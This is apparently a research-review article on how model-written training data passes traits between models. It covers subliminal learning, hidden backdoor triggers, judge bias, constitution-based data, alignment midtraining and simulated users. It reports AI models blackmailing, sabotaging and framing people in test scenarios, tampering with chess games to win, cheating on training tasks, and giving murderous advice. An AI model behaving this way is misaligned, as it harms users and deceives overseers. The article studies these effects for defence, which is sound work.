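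Among students based on Mistral-7B, the judges clearly favoured their own students in two of the three pairs, with scores of 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was about zero, perhaps because those two judges rate answers similarly. Students based on a larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. A judge can also favour students of a related model. When Li and colleagues replaced both judges with other models from the same series, the score was still 8.9%, and with models from an older series it was 2.8%.

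Much of what the students copied was style and formatting. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer in 82% of cases, although the judges were bad at recognising their own students' work. The bias was weaker on mathematics than on writing, where more than one answer can be good. A lab that uses related models to write its training data and check the result could therefore overestimate how well the student behaves.

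A generator's good behaviour may be harder to pass on than its style. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of stopping a model from relying on misleading patterns in its data. Ordinary distillation didn't consistently pass the correction on to student models, many of which relied on those patterns more than their generators did.

Cultural and political preferences can pass from one model to another through text that hardly mentions them. In an experiment called phantom transfer, researchers prompt a model to favour the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan and collect its answers to ordinary instructions. A second model, which knows the target, removes every answer that seems to hint at it. Models trained on the remaining answers still name the target more often. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) reports that later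 work found subtle traces of the preference that the filter had missed, and that people and models can often identify them by reading the answers.

### A favourite animal in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) removed even that possibility by using data with no words in it. *Nature* published it in April 2026.

In the main experiment, the researchers used a prompt to tell one model, the generator, that it loved owls. They gave it a few numbers, asked it to continue the sequence, and discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining sequences without the owl prompt. Finally, they asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

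The student named the generator's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a generator with no favourite, named the same one 12% of the time. The control was needed because fine-tuning on thousands of number sequences could change a model's answers about animals regardless of the generator's favourite. The result held for several animals and trees, and when the generator wrote computer code instead of numbers.

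Cloud and colleagues then tested a harmful trait. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, so they used such a model to generate the training data. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student trained on the rest still became misaligned. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, a student gave the answer that Live Science used as a headline, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

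In the experiment closest to ordinary practice, Cloud and colleagues trained models on step-by-step reasoning about math problems, as labs also do. They kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. Models trained on a misaligned model's reasoning still gave misaligned answers to other questions, while those trained on aligned models' reasoning didn't.

The trait does not seem to pass through meaningful content that the filters missed. Cloud and colleagues asked other models to classify the data, gave models labelled examples to learn from, and read many sequences themselves, but none of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Changing the student gave better evidence. Numbers from a generator based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its favourite animal to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained ordinary references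 to owls, another capable model should have picked them up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model.

### Why imitation moves a student toward its generator

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. If a student starts with the same weights as the model that generated its data, a small step toward imitating that model's outputs also moves the student toward the model in general, or at least not away from it.

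Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and let $\theta_0 + d$ be the generator's weights after it has acquired a trait. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ gives on the training inputs, such as its scores for each possible next number. If $d$ is small, the generator's outputs are approximately

$$f(\theta_0+d) \approx f(\theta_0)+Jd$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and tries to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the generator's:

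$$L(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(\theta)-f(\theta_0+d)\rVert^2$$

At the starting point, the gradient of this loss is approximately $-J^{\top}Jd$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a step of size $\alpha > 0$ moves the student by

$$\Delta \approx \alpha J^{\top}Jd$$

To see whether this is the generator's direction, take the product of the two movements:

$$d\cdot\Delta \approx \alpha\, d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd=\alpha\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

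A squared length is never negative. The product is zero only if $Jd$ is zero, which means the generator's change does not affect its outputs on the training inputs.

Now suppose that the generator acquired its fondness for owls by one small training step on a loss $M$, which is high when a model rarely names owls. Then $d=-\varepsilon\nabla M$ for some small $\varepsilon > 0$, and the student's step changes the owl loss by

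$$\nabla M\cdot\Delta \approx -\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2$$

This is never positive, so the student gets better at naming owls, or at least no worse, without seeing a question about animals.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why. Its number output is $a+b$, and its preference for owls is $b$. The generator's training raises $b$ by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. The student is trained only on the higher number, which could come from either weight, so training raises both equally. When the numbers match, each weight has risen by a half, and the student has half of the generator's extra preference for owls.

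If the two models start from different weights, the student's Jacobian differs from the generator's, so the product is no longer a square and can be positive or negative. If the models have different architectures, their weights don't correspond to each other.

The theorem covers only a single small training step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many. It gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, so the student's preference for owls could end up strong or negligible. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because the generator there had a special prompt but unchanged weights. But Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier. A student learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating its generator, although it trained on no images of digits and none of the outputs that stand for digits.

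### How a prompt gets into the numbers

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for generators that have only a prompt. It argues that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of values added to the model's internal activations. The researchers estimated this vector by averaging the activations with the cat prompt and subtracting their average with a neutral prompt.

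During training, the student's own activations shifted in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed that direction from the generator but left the prompt in place, the numbers it generated passed on almost none of the trait. Removing the learned direction from a trained student eliminated more than half of the effect. The vector also helped predict which traits would pass to a student. For four of the sixteen animals, the vector couldn't make the model name the animal, and no student picked up a preference for any of those four.

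This explanation fits the theorem quite well, because adding a fixed vector to a model's activations is equivalent to changing a few of its weights. The prompt therefore acts as a kind of $d$. But the explanation is probably incomplete, since a vector at one layer can't reproduce everything that students have learned this way.

Part of the signal may simply be how often each number comes first in the generator's sequences. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the generator's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies. In small Pythia models, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo models they acquired 5% to 36%, so the order and context of the numbers seem to matter more there.

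### Is the effect too fragile to matter?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning is an unstable by-product of one training method. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small adjustment to them. The adjustment's rank limits how complicated it can be. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

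Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using the same learning rate at every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a generator with a cat prompt, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly.

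More varied data had this effect, and extra training on the same data did not make up for a lack of variety. When Feng and colleagues repeated 10,000 sequences up to 40 times, the higher-rank students still showed less transfer than they did after two passes over 25,800 different sequences. Their explanation is that a student can memorise a small dataset, but with a large one it is simpler to adopt whatever made the generator write that way. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights made the transfer stronger, even though they sound like a safeguard.

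Nief and colleagues' other main finding still stands. A student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt named the wolf in 50% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 13% when tested without a system prompt. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing, so they didn't test whether changing it weakens the effect. Depending on the prompt makes the effect less reliable but not safe, because a lab might test a model under one prompt and a customer might use it under another that brings out the trait.

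### Skills, hidden triggers and cheating

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that some traits more complicated than a favourite animal can pass the same way. This had been unclear because a favourite animal is harmless and easy to produce with a prompt.

Researchers fine-tuned one generator to count letters, such as the number of times "e" appears in a list of words. It then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers counted correctly 60% of the time, up from 27% before training. No prompt the researchers tried had raised the student above 30% before training. In a version of the experiment with a smaller gain, a control student trained on answers from the original model, before it was fine-tuned to count, didn't improve.

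Another generator answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students trained only on number sequences it had generated, yet they answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, so testing the students without the trigger would not have revealed it.

The most worrying trait was cheating at chess. In this test, the model plays a chess engine that it can't beat fairly, so it can win only by tampering with the game, such as by changing the pieces' positions. Dubiński and colleagues steered a generator to cheat in every game and had it write 100,000 number sequences. Its three students tried to cheat in 58% of their games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of generators that hadn't been steered to cheat. These rates are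 fairly rough because each student played 64 games, but all three students of the cheating generator cheated in at least half of theirs.

The chess students, and those in the main backdoor experiment, learned from the generator's probabilities for each next number, which carry much more information than the finished sequence. When students learned from finished sequences alone, the backdoor needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and reached 17% at best. A lab can access all of its own generator's probabilities, but typically gets only text from another company's online service. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that this transfer is possible, and don't estimate how much happens in commercial training.

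A student model may also acquire a different trait from the one its generator had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to express a related trait, such as a preference for a different colour. A lab that checks only for the generator's known quirks could miss this.

A model can pass on a trait without writing any of the text another model trains on. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, each given a single score by a judge model, and still picked up the judge's hidden trait. The same could happen with the model-written ratings that many labs use, and privacy reviewers would have no reason to look for it.

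### How much depends on a shared base model?

In these experiments, a generator's or student's base model is the model it started from, even if that was already a finished assistant. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes subliminal learning as most consistent when the generator and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues also trained Nemotron, a model from a different family, on their letter-counting data. It counted correctly 9.5% of the time, about the same as its control (9.3%), though it could learn the task easily from direct examples.

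Tang and colleagues show that a student can inherit a preference from a generator with a different base, though strong transfer is unlikely. They paired small models that shared or differed in their starting weights and the order of their pre-training data, then counted how many students had a stronger preference than every control. When generator and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points, though a few students gained much more, up to 61 points.

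When students learned from the generator's probabilities instead of the numbers it wrote, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer is direct, because a generator that favours bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability everywhere, and the student can learn that. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the probabilities, almost nothing passed in one pair of models of different sizes.

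*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a different base model isn't enough protection. Tang and Yen made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and one less willing. Both answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They then trained smaller models on these answers and tested them in scenarios where an AI agent must choose between its objective and someone's safety.

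| Student | Avoided harm after training on the harm-accepting generator | Avoided harm after training on the harm-avoiding generator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 52% |

Granite, an IBM model, doesn't share a base with Qwen. These are large differences to get from training on correct answers to exam questions. But the effect was weaker with generators based on a Mistral model, and Granite students of those generators hardly differed. The students also didn't differ consistently in how often they complied with openly harmful requests.

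It's unclear whether the answers carried the tendency through faint differences in meaning, as in phantom transfer, or through patterns with no meaning. Either way, a lab that read the answers would have had trouble spotting the tendency, because all were correct and none discussed safety.

### What screening and rewriting leave behind

Content screening can remove traits that show up in the text, such as insults, dangerous instructions and obvious opinions, so it's still worth doing. But a filter that reads one example at a time can't remove a pattern that exists only across thousands of harmless examples. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

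A student model can inherit its generator's attitude to harm even after a second model rewrites the data, which labs may already do for privacy. Tang and Yen tested whether rewriting would scramble such hidden patterns, using three rewriters. In every combination, students of the harm-avoiding generator still avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting one.

The rewriters also added tendencies of their own. Tang and Yen took answers from the ordinary version of Qwen3-32B, which they hadn't pushed in either direction, had either Ministral-8B or Granite rewrite them, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results. The student avoided harm 14.5 percentage points less often than before training when Ministral-8B was the rewriter, and 18.6 points more often when Granite was. A lab that rewrites forum posts to protect people like marit72 could change its model's attitude to risk just by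 choosing a different rewriter.

A more precise method is to find the places in the text where two versions of the generator would choose different words, and leave those places out of the student's training. They made up about 2% of the text in Tang and Yen's experiment. Skipping them reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between the two Qwen students from 28 to 20. But finding these places requires a second generator with the opposite tendency, and a lab wouldn't have one for a tendency it doesn't know about.

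Later safety training can help or hurt, depending on the kind. Tang and Yen trained students on pairs of better and worse answers, which raised harm avoidance in the Granite student of the harm-accepting generator from 28% to 66%. A student of the ordinary generator reached 73% after the same training, so some of the inherited difference remained. Training students to imitate safe answers instead reduced the first student's harm avoidance to 4%.

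Some researchers look for the trait in the trained model instead of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) studies whether traits also pass between different kinds of data. It compares the changes in a student's weights with directions that represent particular words in the base model, which can identify a trait without access to the training data. The paper also describes a method by Hu and colleagues that searches for a prompt that would explain the data. Both approaches seem best suited to traits that a word or a short prompt can express, and may do less well on something like letter counting, which no prompt could reproduce.

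### When a lab's own model is the generator

A lab that generates data with its own model often meets the conditions under which subliminal learning is strongest. The generator and student may share a base model, and the lab can use the generator's full probabilities and produce as much varied data as it wants. According to Live Science, Cloud and colleagues warn that if a model becomes misaligned at any point in development, its data could pass the misalignment on to later versions. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the research for *Nature*, told Live Science that such accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

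Privacy law may push labs to generate training data with their own models. A lab that wants to rewrite customers' chats or imitate medical records would probably avoid sending the originals to another company, because that would be a further disclosure it has to justify. A generator from a different model family would be safer against hidden transfer, but the new model would still pick up the generator's visible habits. EngGPT2 and Soofi S, which train on exercises from Qwen and DeepSeek models, are in that position unless the exercises carry something like Tang and Yen's effect.

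The risk in sharing a base model depends on how the generator has changed since it and the student were the same. If the generator is identical to the student's starting point, $d$ is zero and the theorem predicts no movement. But a lab may not fully know how a generator was changed by fine-tuning on an epilepsy forum, or by reinforcement learning on tasks that the generator learned to cheat at.

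Differential privacy limits what hidden signals could reveal about marit72, but it doesn't stop the generator's existing traits from passing to the student. A lab can look for those traits by copying the control from the owl experiment. It would train one student on the generator's data and another on the same prompts answered by the original, unmodified model, then compare how the two behave. This requires an extra training run, and it reveals a difference only if the lab's tests cover the behaviour that changed.

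## Can model-written data make a model better aligned?

Model-written data can make a model better aligned, because a lab can choose which tendencies a generator passes on. In one set of experiments at Anthropic, training on invented documents and stories about a well-behaved AI cut the rate at which a model used blackmail from 65% to 19%. The gain is most dependable when developers have written down the values they want, the generator already acts on those values, and somebody checks the result against real people, though even then later training can undo it.

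### How a written principle becomes training data

The best-known early method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used to train its Claude models since 2023. In the original version, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle written by people, and rewrites the answer. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewrites. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace the human ratings in RLHF.

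Suppose a principle requires the model to consider risks to other people as well as to the user. If marit72 asks about her double vision and mentions her job, a first answer might only reassure her that double vision often fades. The critique should point out that she drives children, and the revision should mention it.

Anthropic's current constitution is much longer than its early list of principles and explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses it to write documents about the constitution, conversations where it might matter, and responses that follow it, and to rank possible responses.

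*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic turned the constitution into training data after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In these tests, an AI agent with a strong goal gets a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases on average.

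The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 model-written examples of an AI declining a very similar temptation. That only reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that made the AI reason about its ethics, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it also explained why.

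A less obvious dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, worked even better for its size. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent a difficult situation for each, draft the user's message and improve it. Claude then wrote a response, which it was told to base on the constitution. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data cut the rate of bad behaviour to about 1%. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, so nearly all the benefit came from checking each response against the constitution.

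Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents that discuss the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. The stories narrate a character's reasons and inner state, which is hard to do in a chat. About 12,000 stories depicted good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. None was specifically about blackmail, yet the documents and stories together produced the drop in the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

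### Pre-training on text about well-behaved AI

Stories might work because a base model has learned from the web how fictional AIs behave, and many of them behave terribly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. For some models, they added synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, making up about 1% of the data. These included news articles, lectures and film plots in which the AI chose either the aligned action or the misaligned one. For another model, they instead filtered out most text about AI.

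They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model trained with documents about aligned AIs 9%. The researchers had built the documents from these scenarios, so that last model had already seen similar problems. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on scenarios from a textbook, for which they had generated no documents.

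The difference remained after standard fine-tuning. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the aligned documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only near the end of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Training on the documents also lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

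These results are striking, but choosing between two labelled options is much easier than behaving well in a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, another on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

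On the multiple-choice scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic chats and agent tasks, the copy trained on aligned AIs did no better overall than the one trained on misaligned AIs. In the chat tests, both did at least as well as the third copy. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have mainly made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

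OpenAI's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two labs used different documents and different later training. Anthropic's documents explained a particular set of values at length, while OpenAI's depicted an AI making a choice in a fictional scenario. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

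### Teaching a model to care about animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to study concern for animals because ordinary safety training mostly ignores it, so they could see the effect of their own data more clearly. They had a model write about 3,000 documents, such as institutional reports, in which concern for animals leads to good results. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Then they used a 26-question test to measure how well each copy reasoned about animal welfare.

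The copy trained on documents scored 77%, while the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40%. But the document-trained copy saw about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so its advantage may come as much from the amount of text as from its form.

It also faded quickly. After fine-tuning on 2,500 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both were about 52%, and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. Commercial assistants get far more fine-tuning than that, although a lab could also train on far more documents.

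More encouragingly, training on documents about animals also made a model more compassionate towards people than training on similar documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. That difference did survive later fine-tuning. This result suggests that the model had learned something broader than a set of phrases about animals.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective, so their template attributed invented research findings to randomly chosen institutions. But a lab that did this on a large scale would be teaching its model kindness with false statements, which fits badly with teaching it honesty.

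### Later training can override the documents

A small amount of contrary data may undo the effect of training on a large number of documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter whose rules for assigning crews ignore price. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

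The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a lab that only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

The documents also didn't reliably teach rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. When Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, training on documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. That's a real improvement, but a lab would want much higher compliance with a rule such as one against deceiving its own staff.

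The shipping world is artificial, and most of these experiments used a single training run. Still, the result matters when labs choose training data for legal reasons. If a lab replaced real medical chats with a few hundred synthetic ones, and the model that generated them tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, the synthetic chats could weaken a principle that the lab had taught its own model with millions of tokens.

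Reinforcement learning can do similar damage. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a model a constitution and then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Learning the constitution slowed the shift towards harmful answers, but by the end the model gave them about as often as one that had never learned it. For 92% of its harmful answers, the model argued in its reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the other model.

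A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can become misaligned in other ways, perhaps because it associates cheating with bad character. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by first training models on documents that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable. The models came to describe it favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned once they learned to cheat.

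Reinforcement learning can also help, if it rewards the right behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The improvements extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. So a lab that trains good values into a model early probably has to support them with later data as well.

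### The generator needs the values too

A constitution doesn't help much if the model writing the data misinterprets it. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice data instead of the larger Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave in the tests. They also tried selecting examples with the model that scored answers during Claude's ordinary training, but this worked even worse than the first attempt, which had reached only 15%. They think the scoring model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an AI should act in such situations.

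Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared generators using identical templates. Training on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7% on the animal test, against 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast. The choice of generator may matter a lot, but each figure comes from a single training run, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged the answers. Judges can favour models trained on their own outputs, as in the preference leakage experiments, so some of Gemini's lead may come from this bias.

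Labs and researchers often give one model several of these jobs. For *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote documents based on Claude's constitution, rewrote them and scored them. This is convenient, but if the model misinterprets a passage in the constitution, it will probably make the same mistake at all three steps. Even documents that express the constitution perfectly could still pass on a hidden trait through subliminal learning.

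### What model-written ratings leave out

Human ratings are imperfect too. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI's raters for an early model agreed with each other 76% of the time, after the company had selected for agreement, and that Anthropic's raters agreed 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but some reflects real differences in values, which a single model's ratings can erase.

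Suppose that 60% of people prefer an answer telling marit72 to stop driving today, and 40% prefer one telling her to ring her doctor first. In the usual method, a scoring model assigns each answer a number, and the difference $g$ between the two numbers predicts how often raters choose the first answer. If a share $p$ of raters choose it, training minimises

$$-p\log\sigma(g)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big), \qquad \sigma(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

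The minimum is where $\sigma(g)=p$, so

$$g=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With human ratings, $p$ is 0.6 and the difference is about 0.4. If a model gives the ratings instead and chooses the majority's answer 99 times out of 100, the difference is about 4.6. Reinforcement learning then pushes the student towards that answer more than ten times as hard, even though the rating model has correctly identified what most people prefer.

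Labs that use human raters can also lose track of how much people disagree, if they keep only the majority's choice. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), merging labels this way rewards a model for being decisive just as much when people are divided as when they agree. But with human raters, a lab can go back to the individual votes.

A lab could instead ask the model to predict the whole range of opinion, but models seem to be bad at this. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) tested them on texts that people had labelled as offensive or not. In one case, two of five people found a text offensive, and the model predicted that none would. Predicting probabilities instead of individual votes didn't solve the problem.

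There is good evidence against a stronger version of this worry, that model ratings systematically side with some demographic groups. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared model and human labels on four datasets in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. The choice of model, the prompt and the amount of human disagreement predicted mismatches between the two far better than the raters' demographics. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

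Both findings can be true. A model could match men and women, or old and young people, equally well on average and still fail to represent the minority within each group. Labelling offensive text is also a narrower task than choosing between two pieces of medical advice, so it's unclear how far the reassuring finding generalizes.

### Simulated users are too easy to help

Some labs also simulate the person asking the question. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that developers use simulated users to generate training data, train models with reinforcement learning, and test them.

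*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people. Both groups played customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, with the same AI agent helping them. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

Simulated customers were more polite than human customers, gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. GPT-5.1 also rated the conversations, and it gave the agent considerably higher scores for being human-like than the people who had talked to it did.

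This matters for alignment because a model may need to ask about things a user hasn't mentioned. The real marit72 might type "seeing double again, is it the lamotrigine?" and not mention that she drives a school bus. A simulated patient would be more likely to give her dose, symptoms and job in the first message. A student model trained on such conversations would get little practice at asking whether she drives.

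A more capable model isn't necessarily better at simulating people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predict people's behaviour better than the finished assistants made from them, and that the gap has grown across generations of Qwen models. Training a model to be a good assistant seems to make it worse at imitating users. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, it resembled them less overall.

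Simulators also represent some people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar shopping tasks. They sorted the tasks into difficulty levels and measured the average gap between the agent's success with people and with simulated users:

$$E=\sum_i w_i\,\big|h_i-m_i\big|$$

Here $h_i$ is the success rate with people at level $i$, $m_i$ is the rate with simulated users, and $w_i$ is the share of the human tasks at that level. A perfect simulator would have a gap of zero.

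| Participants | Gap between real and simulated users (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 17.6 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 15.6 |

For young speakers of Standard American English, the fairest comparison with the other countries, the gap was 13.0 points. The agent also served some groups worse. Among users over 55, it succeeded in 52% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but only 33% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A lab that tested only on simulated users wouldn't see that difference.

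All of these conversations were in English. If simulators have trouble with Indian English, they may well do worse in Marathi, but neither experiment tested this. The same caution applies to ratings of answers in less widely used languages.

### Privacy law limits testing as well as training

Real chats are useful for testing because they contain situations that nobody thought to invent. In the mid-training experiment, OpenAI based one test on ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The company selected conversations that tended to elicit deception, had each new model write the next reply, and used another model to check the new model's reasoning for deception.

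A lab needs a legal basis to test a model on users' chats, just as it does to train on them, since removing names doesn't necessarily make a chat anonymous. Testing may be easier to justify than training under the GDPR, because it uses fewer chats and doesn't put them into the model's parameters. But the lab has to keep the chats if it wants to compare this year's model with next year's, and every successful erasure request changes the test. In India, from May 2027, consent that covers only training probably won't cover testing.

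If a lab replaces those chats with synthetic ones, it may end up training and testing its model on users simulated by the same generator. The test scores could then be misleading. In a similar case, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios that closely resembled their tests improved scores on those tests but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a broader assessment.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulators for broad comparisons, have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the conclusions hold. Paid participants can consent in advance, which avoids much of the legal difficulty, though someone paid to play a worried patient may not behave like a real one.

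How much human checking a lab needs depends on the value it wants to teach. Hardly anyone thinks an AI should blackmail an engineer, so a lab can write a rule against it, use a generator that follows the rule, and recognise failures. It's much harder to specify how firmly a model should tell marit72 to stop driving. A constitution can require both honesty and respect for her choices, but the balance in each example depends on the generator, and only people can tell the lab whether that balance is right.

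## Do a model's quirks grow when its output becomes training data?

A quirk can grow from one model to the next if something in the training process favours it, such as a reward or a rater who likes it. If each new model simply copies the last one's output, the quirk usually stays about the same or fades. Human text in the training data slows the quirk's growth, and a large enough share can stop it from spreading.

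In a feedback loop, each student becomes the generator for the next student, and each repetition is a round.

### What repeated copying loses

The simplest loop replaces the model with a bell curve. Draw $n$ values from a curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, fit a new curve to them, draw $n$ values from that, and repeat. The standard fit measures how far the values lie from their own average $\bar{x}$, which is always at least as close to them as the true mean is. It therefore underestimates the variance:

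$$E[\hat\sigma^2]=\sigma^2-\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

After $t$ rounds the expected variance is $\sigma^2(1-1/n)^t$. With 100 values per round, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, and about 61% is left after 50 rounds. With 10,000 values per round, more than 99% would be left after 50.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when fitting the variance keeps its average constant across generations. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed. A few sequences of repeated fits have very large variances, which keep the average up while nearly all the others collapse.

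In model collapse, models trained on earlier models' output first lose the tails of the original data, meaning its rarest content. Later, they produce a narrow range of outputs that barely resemble the original data.

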